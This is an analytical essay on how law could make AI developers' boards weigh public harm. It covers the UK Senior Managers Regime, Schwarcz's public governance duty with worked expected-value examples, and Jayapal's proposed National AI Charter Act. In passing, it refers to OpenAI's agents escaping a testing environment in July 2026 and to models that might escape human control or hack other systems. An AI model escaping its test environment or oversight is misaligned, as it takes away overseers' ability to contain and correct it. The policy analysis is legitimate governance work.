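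The same system could help at an AI lab, where many people work on each model and each could plausibly blame another team after an accident. If the law had required OpenAI to name one executive responsible for the security of its testing, that person would have had a strong reason to check the environment that its agents escaped from in July 2026. In a 2020 review, most banks told regulators that the regime had improved behavior, though they had little reason to say otherwise.

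The regime applies to the whole banking industry, and regulators can enforce it without waiting for shareholders to sue. Under the regulators' conduct rules, senior managers and most other bank staff must personally pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. This duty to outsiders exists alongside directors' ordinary duty to the company, but it protects only customers, so an AI law would have to extend it to everyone else a model might harm.

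In July 2025 Britain's Treasury and its two main financial regulators proposed changes meant to halve the regime's burden on firms. Firms would have more time to seek approval for a temporary replacement when a manager left unexpectedly, and later legislation would reduce the number of roles that needed approval in advance. Senior managers would still be personally responsible. Fewer approvals might do little harm, since managers could still be penalised after a breach, but regulators would lose some chances to stop an unsuitable person from taking the job.

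### Four ways to change a board

These cases involve four kinds of rule. A law can govern who sits on a board, what the board must do, what executives personally risk, or whom the directors serve. Each kind would have a quite different effect on an AI developer that is ready to release a new model.

Suppose waiting six months to release a model would cost the company $500 million but remove a 1 percent chance of a disaster. The disaster would destroy the company, worth $20 billion, and do $100 billion of damage to other people. The company's expected loss from releasing the model now is 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million. That is less than the cost of waiting, so directors who serve only the company will release it. Yet the expected damage to everyone else is $1 billion, twice the cost of waiting.

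| What the rule governs | Examples | Effect on the decision to release |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | The FDIC's independent majority; California's directors with safety experience | The board may estimate the risk better, but releasing the model still pays |
| What the board must do | California's quarterly safety reports; Ofwat's objectives for boards | Officials may learn of the risk in time to act |
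| What executives personally risk | California's bonus plans; the Senior Managers Regime | Executives will wait if they stand to lose enough |
| Whom directors serve | Anglian's articles; the FDIC's stakeholder sentence, on its strongest reading | Directors count the $1 billion and wait |

The personal risk to executives would have to be large. An immediate release gains the company $300 million on average, so an executive who owns 0.1 percent of it gains $300,000. Losing a $10 million bonus after a disaster would cost that executive only $100,000 on average. If fines, lost pay and a ban from the industry cost $50 million instead, the average loss would be $500,000, and the executive would prefer to wait. Heavy penalties can therefore restrain a company without changing whom its directors serve, if executives expect regulators to impose them.

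Regulators have often made rules about who sits on a board, what it must do and what executives personally risk, but they have rarely addressed whom directors serve. The FDIC withdrew its one ambiguous sentence on this question, and Anglian's shareholders adopted their clause voluntarily and can repeal it. None of these regulators has imposed anything like the duty to the public that law professor Steven Schwarcz has proposed for managers of financial firms whose failure could damage the whole economy.

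## What would a duty to the public do that a rule does not?

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tried to make financial firms more careful by tying managers' interests to those of investors, for example by linking pay to long-term results. Schwarcz (2016), in *Misalignment*, argues that this missed the main problem, because a risk can be good for investors and terrible for everyone else. When a very large firm collapses, it may drag down other firms and cause a recession, but its shareholders lose only what they invested. Schwarcz would therefore give the directors of such firms, alongside their duty to investors, a "public governance duty" to society not to take excessive risks that could do this kind of damage.

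Suppose a company is considering a project with a 99 percent chance of earning its investors $10 billion and a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost investors $5 billion and the public $2 trillion. On average, investors gain 99 percent of $10 billion minus 1 percent of $5 billion, or $9.85 billion. The public loses 1 percent of $2 trillion on average, or $20 billion. Society as a whole therefore loses $10.15 billion on average, yet directors who serve only investors should approve the project. Paying these directors in shares they had to hold for ten years would not change their minds, because the project is good for shareholders.

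A duty to the public matters mainly when no rule covers a project, because directors must already obey any rule that forbids it. Schwarcz expects such gaps to be common in finance, because regulators write rules for the firms and markets they know, and the industry then changes. Directors considering a new kind of project either understand it already or can find out, so a duty that covers all their decisions does not go out of date in the same way. This argument applies at least as well to AI.

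Schwarcz would apply the duty only to financial firms that a regulator had designated as systemically important, because almost everything a company does affects somebody and no board could weigh all of it. Large American financial firms must already have risk committees, but these look at dangers to the firm. In the keynote address *Regulating Corporate Governance in the Public Interest*, Schwarcz said that the committees may not even have legal authority to consider dangers to the public. Iceland has gone further, at least in law, by requiring certain financial firms to operate in the interests of both their shareholders and the whole economy.

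### How directors would weigh the harm

Directors could weigh public harm informally, as they weigh any other cost, or they could follow a formula that would protect them from liability. Schwarcz sees drawbacks in the informal method. It leaves little for outsiders to check, and colleagues may press a cautious director to favor profit, which Schwarcz often experienced as a director. The formula compares two amounts:

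expected gain to investors = (chance of success × gain) − (chance of failure × loss)

expected cost to the public = chance of failure × chance that this ruins the firm × public cost of its ruin

In Schwarcz's example, a project has an 80 percent chance of earning $50 million and a 20 percent chance of losing $20 million, so the expected gain to investors is $36 million. If the project fails, there is a 10 percent chance that the firm fails too, which would cost the public $500 million. The expected public cost is 20 percent of 10 percent of $500 million, or $10 million, so the directors may go ahead. If the firm's failure would instead cost the public $1.5 billion, the expected public cost is $30 million. The expected gain is still larger, but the project might count as excessive, because Schwarcz wants the gain to exceed the cost "considerably" as a margin of safety.

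The government would supply the figure for what the firm's ruin would cost the public, perhaps by estimating the cost of a rescue. The directors would supply the other figures, because they know the project better than anyone outside the firm.

An AI law would have to change the formula because it counts harm to the public only if the firm fails. That makes sense for a bank, whose collapse hurts people, but a model that helped someone start an epidemic would hurt people whether or not its developer went bankrupt. Suppose the $5 billion loss in the earlier case had only a 5 percent chance of ruining the developer. The formula would put the expected public cost at $1 billion instead of $20 billion, and the project would pass easily.

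Even with that correction, much would depend on the directors' estimate of the chance of disaster:

| Estimated chance of disaster | Investors' expected gain | Public's expected loss | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.85 billion | $20 billion | Loss of $10.15 billion |
| 0.4% | $9.94 billion | $8 billion | Gain of $1.94 billion |
| 0.2% | $9.97 billion | $4 billion | Gain of $5.97 billion |

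Directors who put the chance at 0.2 percent could easily justify approving the project. Nobody could prove them wrong beforehand, and a court would struggle to do so even afterward, since a single disaster is consistent with any of these estimates. Putting a monetary value on harm that includes thousands of deaths is no easier. Officials could publish a figure for each kind of disaster and require directors either to use an outside evaluator's estimate of the chance or to explain in writing why they had not. Both steps would make the duty easier to enforce but also more like a rule.

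### If a rival would do it anyway

Competition creates a further problem for a duty that leaves the decision to directors. Suppose they believe that if they abandon the project, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will carry it out with the same risk. Abandoning it would then reduce the public's expected loss of $20 billion by only a tenth, or $2 billion, and would mean giving up $9.85 billion. Directors who honestly counted all the harm to the public could therefore still decide to go ahead.

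If the directors of every lab reasoned this way, every lab would go ahead, much as in the example of the two labs, even though all the directors now cared about the public. A rule that forbids the project avoids this, because it applies whatever directors expect their rivals to do. A statute could bring the duty closer to such a rule by requiring directors to count the full harm as if no rival existed. That would work among labs under the same law, but a board worried about a foreign lab could reasonably object that its restraint protected nobody.

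### What the model statute provides

Schwarcz drafted a short model law, the Public Governance Duty Act. He thinks Congress would be the best body to pass it, because a state that acted alone might drive companies to incorporate elsewhere. Under the Act, before taking a risk that could reasonably cause the firm to fail, a director would have to weigh the benefits and costs, including the potential harm to the public, and conclude that the firm should take the risk. Directors would be liable for up to $250,000 per violation, a figure Schwarcz offers only as a suggestion.

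Since shareholders would not sue over harm to other people, a government agency would enforce the Act. Schwarcz leaves its exact powers open but suggests they could include stopping a project. Private citizens could also sue in the agency's name, as they already can over fraud against the federal government. The complaint would stay secret for up to 60 days while the agency decided whether to take over the case. If it did, the person who sued would receive 15 to 30 percent of the proceeds. If it declined, that person could continue alone and keep all of them.

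The agency might not hear of a violation until the firm had collapsed, so employees would have a right to report violations. Directors would have to report them, and could be fined up to $20,000 for willfully staying silent. The firm could not punish anyone for reporting. These provisions would suit an AI lab well, since its researchers are often the first to see that a model is dangerous.

The penalties are very small compared with the rewards. A director who owned 0.1 percent of the company in the illustrative case would expect to gain $9.85 million from the project, about 39 times the maximum penalty. So the Act would have to rely mainly on the power to stop a project, if Congress granted that power, and on directors' reluctance to break the law. Schwarcz hopes the duty would gradually change how directors see their job. That is possible but hard to count on in an industry that moves as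 fast as AI.

### Can directors serve two masters?

The usual objection to such a duty is that people who answer to two groups end up answering to neither. *Private Profits and Public Business*, a 2025 article in the Texas Law Review, explains that if managers may balance the interests of competing groups, each group finds it harder to hold them to account, and the managers find it easier to serve themselves. For example, the board of an AI lab that wanted to release a model early could tell investors that the release would be profitable and tell officials that patients needed the medical research.

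Schwarcz's formula partly answers this objection. Unlike the FDIC's withdrawn sentence about stakeholders, it specifies which interest prevails. Directors serve investors until the expected harm to the public comes too close to the expected gain. They already serve investors within the limits of the criminal law, and few people would say this gives them two masters. But the objection still fully applies to the informal method, which the model statute lets directors choose instead.

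John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon, in a 2014 article that Schwarcz cites, see less conflict between serving investors and serving the public. Like the stockholder in the Meta case, they focus on investors who own many companies. The failure of one company does these investors little harm, but a collapse of the whole economy would hurt them, so they should want managers to take less risk of causing one. Armour and Gordon would have a board committee review such risks and would make directors liable for systemic harm, up to a limit based on their income. They suggest that this liability might have to come from federal law. The Delaware court rejected the Meta stockholder's argument.

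Their argument fits a financial crisis better than an AI disaster. In the illustrative case, investors who owned a share of every company would oppose the project only if those companies bore about half or more of the $2 trillion loss. Much of the damage from an engineered epidemic would instead be to people's lives and health. Founders and early employees, who may hold most of their wealth in a single lab, have even less reason to think like owners of the whole economy.

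### Hindsight, caution and insurance

After a disaster, even a reasonable decision can look reckless. Schwarcz would therefore let the business judgment rule still protect directors who used at least "slight care" in weighing the harm or followed the formula in good faith. He would deny that protection to grossly negligent directors, partly because the rule presumes that directors have no conflict of interest, but those who own shares have one when the public's interests differ from shareholders'.

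Slight care is a very low standard. A board could hire a consultant, record an estimate of 0.2 percent and probably avoid liability. This protects honest directors from being blamed in hindsight, but also shields careless ones from nearly all liability. The duty would catch directors who never considered the public, and those who relied on an estimate they knew was false, if an employee came forward with messages that proved it.

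Another worry is that good people will refuse to serve as directors, or that boards will turn down valuable projects. When British regulators proposed criminal penalties for the managers of failed banks in 2014, some bank directors threatened to quit. Schwarcz replies that the duty is much milder than those penalties. Directors would not have to prove a project safe, and they would need to weigh public harm only for risks that could bring down the firm.

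The duty is meant to make AI developers somewhat more cautious, but the formula could also block projects that nearly everyone would want, because it counts gains to investors but not gains to the public. A medical model that would earn its developer $1 billion and save patients $50 billion, with an expected public harm of $2 billion, would fail the test. An AI law could count the patients' savings, but then the board that wanted an early release could use the medical research as an excuse after all.

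Companies usually buy insurance that pays when their directors are liable, which removes much of the deterrent. But without insurance, fewer people would agree to serve, and there might be too little money to make private lawsuits worthwhile. Insurers might also refuse to cover a harm with no upper limit. As a compromise, Schwarcz proposes capping the liability and making each director personally pay at least 10 percent of it, without reimbursement. Under the suggested cap, that minimum is $25,000, which would do little to deter a director who expected to gain $9.85 million. A cap based on income, as Armour and Gordon propose, would deter directors more, especially if the law counted gains on shares as income.

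### Profit-seeking directors in a regulated industry

Kovvali and Macey (2023), in *The Corporate Governance of Public Utilities*, describe electric companies whose investors want too little risk, while Schwarcz worries about investors who want too much. In an ordinary company, shareholders receive whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else, so they benefit when managers run it well. Regulators limit what a utility's shareholders can earn, and most of the benefit of good management goes to customers through lower bills or more reliable power. These shareholders therefore have little reason to support innovation but a strong reason to court the officials who set their returns. Kovvali and Macey think this helps explain recent scandals, including accusations that the utilities FirstEnergy and ComEd bribed officials for favorable treatment.

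They conclude that a utility's directors should owe duties to its customers and that courts should defer less to its managers. But they concede that such reforms are "difficult, and perhaps impossible, to implement effectively", and they want tighter outside rules whether managers represent shareholders or customers.

This argument does not apply directly to AI developers, because their profits are not limited. Their shareholders' losses are limited, however, to what they invested, and the public bears the rest of the harm from a disaster. Both arguments start from the observation that shareholders oversee a company's decisions poorly when most of the consequences fall on someone else. If Congress regulated AI developers' returns as it might a utility's, investors would have less to gain from a gamble but more reason to court the regulator.

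### Should the law require what OpenAI and Anthropic tried?

Some AI companies have adopted a public purpose voluntarily. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) asks whether others should be encouraged or required to do the same, and concludes that governments should not treat such structures as a standard. A structure would have to improve a company's decisions without driving away so much money and talent that society lost more than it gained. Weiss thinks existing structures seldom do both.

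Independent directors with formal control may still give way to whoever supplies the company's money or computing power. They may also know too little about the technology to notice a danger that a founder would see. Limits on investors' returns, which OpenAI once used, can discourage safety. In Weiss's example, a company worth $100 million has two equal owners and is considering a safety feature that is equally likely to raise its value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. An owner with no cap would gain $2.5 million on average. An owner whose return is capped at $50 million would gain nothing if the value rose and lose $5 million if it fell, an average loss of $2.5 million. The capped owner therefore has a financial reason to vote against the feature.

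Directors of ordinary companies already have wide freedom to put safety first, and Weiss adds that investors in startups rarely sue founders, because a reputation for suing would lose them future deals. Becoming a public benefit corporation changes little. Its directors must balance profit and public benefit, but they satisfy that duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve, so they are free to show restraint but seldom have to.

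Weiss makes a good case that voluntary structures are fragile, but the case against a compulsory duty is weaker. A voluntary structure deters investors in large part because they can take their money to a competitor without one. If every licensed lab's directors had the same duty, investors who wanted to back an American frontier developer could not avoid it. Weiss also accepts that a few celebrated startups can bear the cost of such a structure, and frontier developers are among the most sought-after investments in the world. The point about informal power still holds, because directors with a duty to the public would depend on investors to fund the next data center. But the directors could at least tell investors that the law gave them no choice.

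Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, are also skeptical of the labs' unusual structures. They nevertheless want state corporate law to require the board of every AI startup to have an AI Safety Committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would monitor the risks of the company's technology, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require periodic audits. Fan and Nguyen modeled the committee on the audit committees of public companies and acknowledge that it would be a real expense for startups.

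They write that the committee would make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", so it would not change whom directors serve. In the illustrative case, even if three experts correctly put the chance of disaster at 1 percent, a board that served only shareholders would still have reason to approve the project. The committee would be more useful combined with a public duty, since it could produce the estimate that the duty requires. Making the committee a condition of a federal license would also be safer than leaving it to state law, because a company can choose where to incorporate.

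### A duty to the public, or to the regulator?

People usually owe a legal duty to someone who can sue them for breaking it. Under Schwarcz's model statute, the agency can sue and so can volunteers acting in its name, but victims get no right to compensation. The directors therefore legally answer to the agency. Their duty is also close to an ordinary rule. Before taking a very large risk, they must honestly estimate the harm to other people and decide whether the risk is justified.

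A duty to the public would apply even to decisions that nobody in government had foreseen. A version written for AI could also require a developer's board to refuse to sell the company to a reckless buyer, even where Delaware law would otherwise make it take the highest bid.

If only the regulator can enforce the duty, however, directors have little to fear from it when the regulator is weak or friendly to the industry. *Private Profits and Public Business* points out that American agencies already have some power over executives' pay and jobs in defense, energy and finance, but have avoided using it. Under Schwarcz's plan, private suits would make directors answerable to citizens as well. At the suggested penalty, a citizen whose case the agency took over would receive at most $75,000 for each director, which would attract few lawyers to a case against a frontier developer. A maximum penalty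 of $50 million would raise that maximum reward to $15 million, but it would also attract weak claims. The model statute would let the agency take over a private suit or leave it alone, but would give it no express power to end one.

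## What would the National AI Charter Act framework require?

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released the National AI Charter Act framework on October 1, 2026. It proposes a federal charter that would put its broadest duty on the company itself, whereas the duty to the public that Schwarcz proposes would fall on a company's directors. The charter would also reserve some board seats for outsiders. The framework has not been introduced as a bill, so many of its legal details remain open.

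Every AI company would need a charter to do business in the United States. According to Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), the plan's round-the-clock oversight, strict safety mandates and separation of businesses come from national bank charters, and its federal testing before release comes from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. A company that rejected the terms, broke them or endangered the public would have to shut down.

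### One charter for many harms

Jayapal's essay *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) explains the reasoning. It begins with Sam, a 19-year-old who asked ChatGPT how to use drugs responsibly, received false medical information and died. Jayapal argues that deaths like this one, mass surveillance and AI agents that hack other systems all stem from the structure of the market and the pursuit of profit. When Congress treats them as separate problems, lobbyists can divide the victims and stall narrow bills one at a time.

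The charter would cover much more than catastrophic risk. Companies could not deploy models that might escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. They also could not offer chatbots that make children emotionally dependent, or use AI to deny people health care or housing. They would need authorization to use copyrighted works, trade secrets or anyone's likeness, Broadband Breakfast reports. A "Monopoly Data Tax" on what technology companies have earned from personal data would fund direct payments to all Americans.

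This breadth could bring parents, artists and unions into the same coalition as people worried about weapons. It would also give more industries a reason to oppose the plan and complicate enforcement. Closing a company might be a fair response to a model that helps build weapons, but it would hardly be fair for the use of an unlicensed photograph. Jayapal wants charter violations to have mandatory consequences, but officials who thought a consequence too harsh might avoid finding a violation.

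The ban on facilitating crime would need much narrower wording. A model that can write a business letter can also write a fraudulent one, so no general-purpose model could pass the test if it were applied literally.

Dayen (2026), in *Organized Money*, a podcast from The American Prospect, calls corporate charters "an old but reliable method" of regulation. The episode also raises the objection that new rules may not help if the government doesn't enforce the ones it has. Jayapal's announcement partly answers this. The charter would leave existing federal, state and local laws in place, spell out how they apply to AI, and make breaking them a charter violation as well. An agency unwilling to sue a company would probably also be unwilling to close it. But a company that needs a charter has to wait for officials to approve it, so their inaction would work in the company's favor only after approval.

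The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the Democrats about to take over Congress think action is needed because AI is growing so rapidly. Jayapal's plan would compete with other proposals, including the Sanders-Casar permit system, and would face the same risk of a veto.

### A $50 billion developer applies for a charter

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion trains its own frontier models, owns $15 billion of data centers and runs a small search engine. A large cloud company holds 10 percent of the developer's shares.

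The developer would first have to break itself up. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. A chartered AI company also could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The developer would therefore sell its data centers and rent computing power, and sell or close its search engine. The framework also prohibits arrangements such as cross-equity stakes, interlocking executive boards and exclusive bundling deals, so the cloud company would probably have to sell its $5 billion holding.

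*Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) compares the plan to the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. In 2021 she introduced a bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that created conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but it did not become law.

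Amazon, headquartered in Jayapal's district, shows how hard it would be to classify a company's businesses. It runs an enormous store, rents out computing power, develops its own Nova models and offers AI models through its Bedrock service. Amazon clearly could not keep all of these businesses together, but Bedrock might count as either infrastructure or an AI system.

Separation might make it cheaper for the developer to hold back a model. A company that rents computing power can rent less, whereas one that owns $15 billion of data centers pays for them even when they are idle. But labs often commit to renting for years, and the developer would also lose some of its richest potential investors.

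The developer would have to add three people to its board: a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. It would appoint an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. It would also have to recognize union representation and bargain with its workers.

Congress would have to approve any developer worth at least $1 billion before it could operate. A new National AI Charter Authority would manage federal testing, oversee compliance and decide whether smaller companies could operate. Charter fees would fund the Authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

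A vote in Congress would be public and would have more democratic authority than an agency's decision. But an agency considering a bank charter has to apply published criteria, and applicants can read its earlier decisions. Members of Congress could vote against a developer for any reason, including one unrelated to safety. A $50 billion company could afford to lobby all of them, while a challenger worth $1.1 billion might not be able to.

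Congress could also face an unmanageable number of votes. If 200 companies were worth $1 billion or more, it would have to consider 200 applications at the start and then an average of 20 renewals a year. Even if courts let Congress decide on companies one at a time, a bill would have to specify what happens when Congress doesn't vote. Congressional approval would mean little if the developer could keep operating, but if it had to stop, a committee chair could close it by never scheduling a hearing.

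The $1 billion threshold is based on a company's valuation, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A $900 million company with a model that could design viruses would apply to the Authority, while a $2 billion company selling scheduling software might have to seek approval from Congress. The smaller company might also cross the threshold when it next raised money, and a bill would have to specify whether it then needed a second approval.

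### Testing a model before release

A chartered developer would have to demonstrate the safety of a new high-risk model in an isolated government testing facility and get federal approval before releasing it. The developer would have the burden of proof, as in the certificate process for utilities.

An isolated facility makes sense after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. But they escaped during a test, so officials would need to use the charter's continuing oversight to reach models that a developer had not yet tried to release. Sending a model to a government site would also create another copy that thieves could target. Wills's supervision plan reduces that risk by letting officials study a model at the developer's offices.

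The comparison with nuclear materials is useful for deciding who should bear the burden of proof, but less useful for deciding what counts as proof. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave if a pump fails, but nobody can make a similar calculation for a frontier model. "Demonstrating safety" might therefore mean passing a fixed list of tests, which a developer could train its model to pass, or proving something that no developer can yet prove. The first standard might delay a release by a few weeks, while the second could keep the model off the market indefinitely.

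Government officials and certified nonprofits could also test models that have been approved and are already in use. This would help them find dangers that appear only after millions of people have tried a model.

### From the first certification to renewal

Every quarter of the ten-year charter, executives would certify the developer's safety and compliance under penalty of perjury. Federal perjury law generally punishes people for swearing to something they do not believe, so an executive who honestly but mistakenly certified a model as safe would not be guilty. A more useful certificate would state that the developer had run every required test and reported every failure. Prosecutors could check those facts, and executives would have good reason to demand written assurances from their staff before signing.

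Jayapal adds in an essay in The Capitol Forum that executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offenses. Those consequences could apply to an executive who ignored obvious warnings but never lied.

The developer would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown system that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. This could work quickly for a model running on servers the developer controls or rents, but it could not shut down copies that people have already downloaded. If strictly applied, the requirement would stop American companies from releasing powerful models for free download. Supporters could defend such a ban on safety grounds, but Congress should decide on it openly rather than impose it indirectly through a shutdown rule. A bill could also limit an inspector's order to, say, 48 hours unless a senior official confirmed it, since hospitals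 and other services might depend on the model.

Officials could order the developer to split up further if it used its market power to suppress competitors or lock in users. The developer would also remain subject to state AI laws, so the charter would not offer the relief from state rules that attracts crypto companies to federal bank charters.

The developer would need approval again after ten years, and it could be refused. In 1811, Congress declined, by a single vote in each house, to renew the 20-year charter that the First Bank of the United States had received in 1791. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the bank's successor in 1832. A developer approaching its tenth year would have to take the risk of refusal seriously and would probably spend heavily on lobbying.

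Under a ten-year charter, a company approved in December 2016 would be facing its first renewal now. Its original approval would have come before researchers published the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. Renewal alone could not keep up with the technology, so most of the restraint would have to come from testing and supervision between renewals.

### What comes from banks and what comes from reactors

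Jayapal's two models account for only part of the plan.

| What the developer must do | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Get a federal charter | Banks | A bank gets deposit powers; the developer gets only permission |
| Win approval from Congress | Neither | Federal agencies now approve national banks and reactors |
| Give up data centers and other businesses | Banks | Bank law does not separate a bank from its own computers |
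| Add safety, union and public-interest directors | Neither | National bank law reserves no such seats |
| Pass tests before release | Nuclear materials and weapons | Nobody can yet calculate how a model will behave |
| Certify compliance every quarter | Partly banks | Banks file quarterly financial reports, not certificates of public safety |
| Accept round-the-clock oversight | Banks and reactors | Officials have much less experience of judging AI |
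| Prevent systemic risks and public harm | Neither | Bank rules mainly protect the bank, its depositors and the insurance fund |
| Keep an emergency shutdown system | Reactors | Downloaded copies would keep running |
| Seek renewal after ten years | Reactors, loosely | Reactor licenses run for up to 40 years; national bank charters do not expire |

The bank and nuclear precedents mostly support the mandate route. Neither includes the new directors or the duty to prevent public harm, so Jayapal would have to defend those on their own merits.

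### Whom would the new directors serve?

If the developer's board had nine members, the other six could always outvote the three new directors. The new directors could still influence decisions before a vote, because directors see papers that outsiders don't, and Delaware law lets them inspect a company's books and records for purposes related to their role. With the chief safety officer also reporting to the board, the other six would find it harder to claim that nobody had warned them.

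Under ordinary corporate law, directors owe the same loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders no matter who nominated them, so adding a public-interest director does not by itself create a duty to the public. If releasing a model were lawful and profitable but dangerous to outsiders, that director would legally have to serve the same interests as the other directors. The framework leaves open whether the director would instead serve the public. A bill could settle the question by stating that this director, or every director, may or must put public safety ahead of the company's profit.

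Much would also depend on who chose the public-interest director, since a developer that could pick its own would be tempted to pick someone agreeable. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a campaign plan, cites the Federal Reserve as a precedent for public-interest directors who are independent of banks, but this is only partly right. Each of the Fed's 12 regional banks has nine directors, six of whom are supposed to represent the public. The region's commercial banks elect three of those six, and the Federal Reserve Board appoints the other three.

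Government appointment does not guarantee a director's independence either. In the 1860s Congress chartered the Union Pacific railroad and let the president appoint several of its directors. They failed to stop insiders from overcharging the railroad through a construction company called Crédit Mobilier. One of these directors, Congressman James Brooks, was implicated in the scandal over Crédit Mobilier's shares, and the House censured him in 1873. Rules against financial conflicts are stricter today, but a public-interest director at an AI lab would still need to be barred from owning its shares or taking a job there soon after leaving the board.

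The union representative would speak for employees, whose interests sometimes match the public's. Engineers may be the first to notice a dangerous model, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the statement asking for help to slow development. But in 2023 OpenAI's staff, many of whom stood to share in its profits, helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. Large German companies have had worker representatives on their supervisory boards for decades, so such seats can work. Those representatives are mainly there to represent employees, though, and an AI law could not assume that employees would protect everyone else.

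Abdul for Senate would go further than Jayapal on both corporate purpose and board votes. Every frontier lab would have to become a public benefit corporation, with "First, do no harm" as an operating standard in its charter. More than half of the board would be under what the plan calls democratic control, and that majority could stop a release. But public benefit corporation status leaves directors so much freedom that it would add little unless the "do no harm" standard was enforceable.

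### What Warren's two bills did differently

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018 would have required American corporations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to get a federal charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. It would have explicitly required their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of employees, customers, communities and others affected by the company. Employees would have elected at least 40 percent of the board, compared with one union representative under Jayapal's plan.

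Warren's bill was weaker on enforcement by the public. Shareholders could have sued directors who neglected the other groups but, as at Anthropic, they would have had little reason to sue when the neglect raised profits. The bill also had no system for testing dangerous products, because it was meant for large companies in general.

In July 2023 Warren and Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. It would have created a commission to regulate online platforms and required the dominant ones to hold a license. The commission, rather than shareholders, would have been the main enforcer. The bill would have imposed duties on companies, such as protecting users' data, but it did not set out to change whom their directors served.

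Neither the 2018 bill nor the 2023 bill became law. Jayapal's framework includes board seats, like the 2018 bill, and a specialized regulator, like the 2023 bill. Jayapal has written that AI companies should serve the public interest "instead of their shareholders", which would go further than Warren's 2018 bill, under which directors would balance shareholders' interests with other interests. A bill that matched Jayapal's goal would need to define directors' duties at least as clearly as Warren's did.

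### What a duty on the company would change

The framework's duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm falls on the company. If the directors of the $50 billion developer knew that a release would violate this duty, they would have to stop it, as they would if it violated any other law. But they would still owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders.

The difference matters when a violation is uncertain. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could delay a model for six months, at a cost of $1 billion, and thereby remove a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and do far more damage to other people. The company's own expected loss from an immediate release is 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. Directors who count only the company's losses would therefore release the model, while directors with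 a duty to the public would wait.

A duty on the company could produce the same decision if the directors feared losing the charter. If they thought release added a 2 percent chance that officials would find a violation and close the developer, even without a disaster, the expected loss from release would rise by $1 billion to about $1.5 billion, and waiting would be cheaper. If they thought the added chance was only 0.5 percent, the total would be about $750 million, and the developer would release the model.

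A bill would also need to define what it means to "prevent" public harm. Almost every widely used product hurts somebody, so no company could prevent all harm. If the duty required only reasonable care, courts could apply a familiar standard, but a developer might satisfy it by copying equally reckless rivals. Congress could avoid that by having the Authority set a minimum level of safety for the most serious risks.

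### How the framework does on the three tests

The framework does fairly well at binding every competitor. It would cover all AI companies that do business in the United States, which could include a Chinese lab that sells its models to Americans. But a foreign lab could still build the same models for customers elsewhere. Congress could also treat American labs unequally by approving one company faster than its rival or by attaching easier conditions to its charter.

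The bigger uncertainty is who counts as a competitor. Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. A broad definition could cover a bank that trains its own model to detect fraud and forbid it to own a banking business, which cannot be what Jayapal intends. A narrow one might miss a company that modifies someone else's powerful model. Congress could start with developers of frontier models and separately list the uses, such as chatbots for children, that need their own rules.

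The framework is meant to change whom directors must serve, but it has no clear mechanism for doing so. It would change who sits on the board and what the company must do. Neither change would require the six directors other than the public-interest advocate to put the public first, and even the advocate might owe the usual duty to stockholders.

Enforcement under the framework looks stronger than at Anthropic because the public would not have to rely on stockholders to act. Inspectors could order a shutdown, executives could face prosecution, and the Authority would watch for breaches of the charter. Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal also says the framework would strengthen the position of prosecutors and private plaintiffs under laws that already apply to AI. A bill would still have to specify whether people harmed by a model could sue for breach of the new duty itself, and whether they could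 sue directors or only the company.

Congress could combine Warren's 2018 language on directors with Jayapal's system of public enforcement. Directors of every chartered developer would then owe a duty to more than the company, and officials could act if directors ignored it. Directors would also need guidance on how to weigh a danger to the public against a gain to investors, which neither a balancing clause nor an extra board seat would provide.

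## Could a license be refused or withdrawn, in law and in practice?

Under Jayapal's framework, a developer that broke its charter would have to shut down. The other conditions depend on that threat, because a lab that expected to keep its license regardless could ignore them. A court might block a shutdown, or officials might be unwilling to order one. Because no license to train frontier models has existed, no American court has ruled on one, and lawyers have to reason from cases about software, radio stations, banks and driver's licenses.

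### Does a training license restrict speech?

The First Amendment makes courts suspicious of any prior restraint, meaning a government order that blocks speech before it happens. A license is permission given in advance, so if building or releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing law has to pass much stricter tests.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express an idea to another person. They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged a rule that required a license to export an encryption program. Judges treated the readable source code as speech but did not extend this to the version that only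 computers read. The case ended without a binding precedent.

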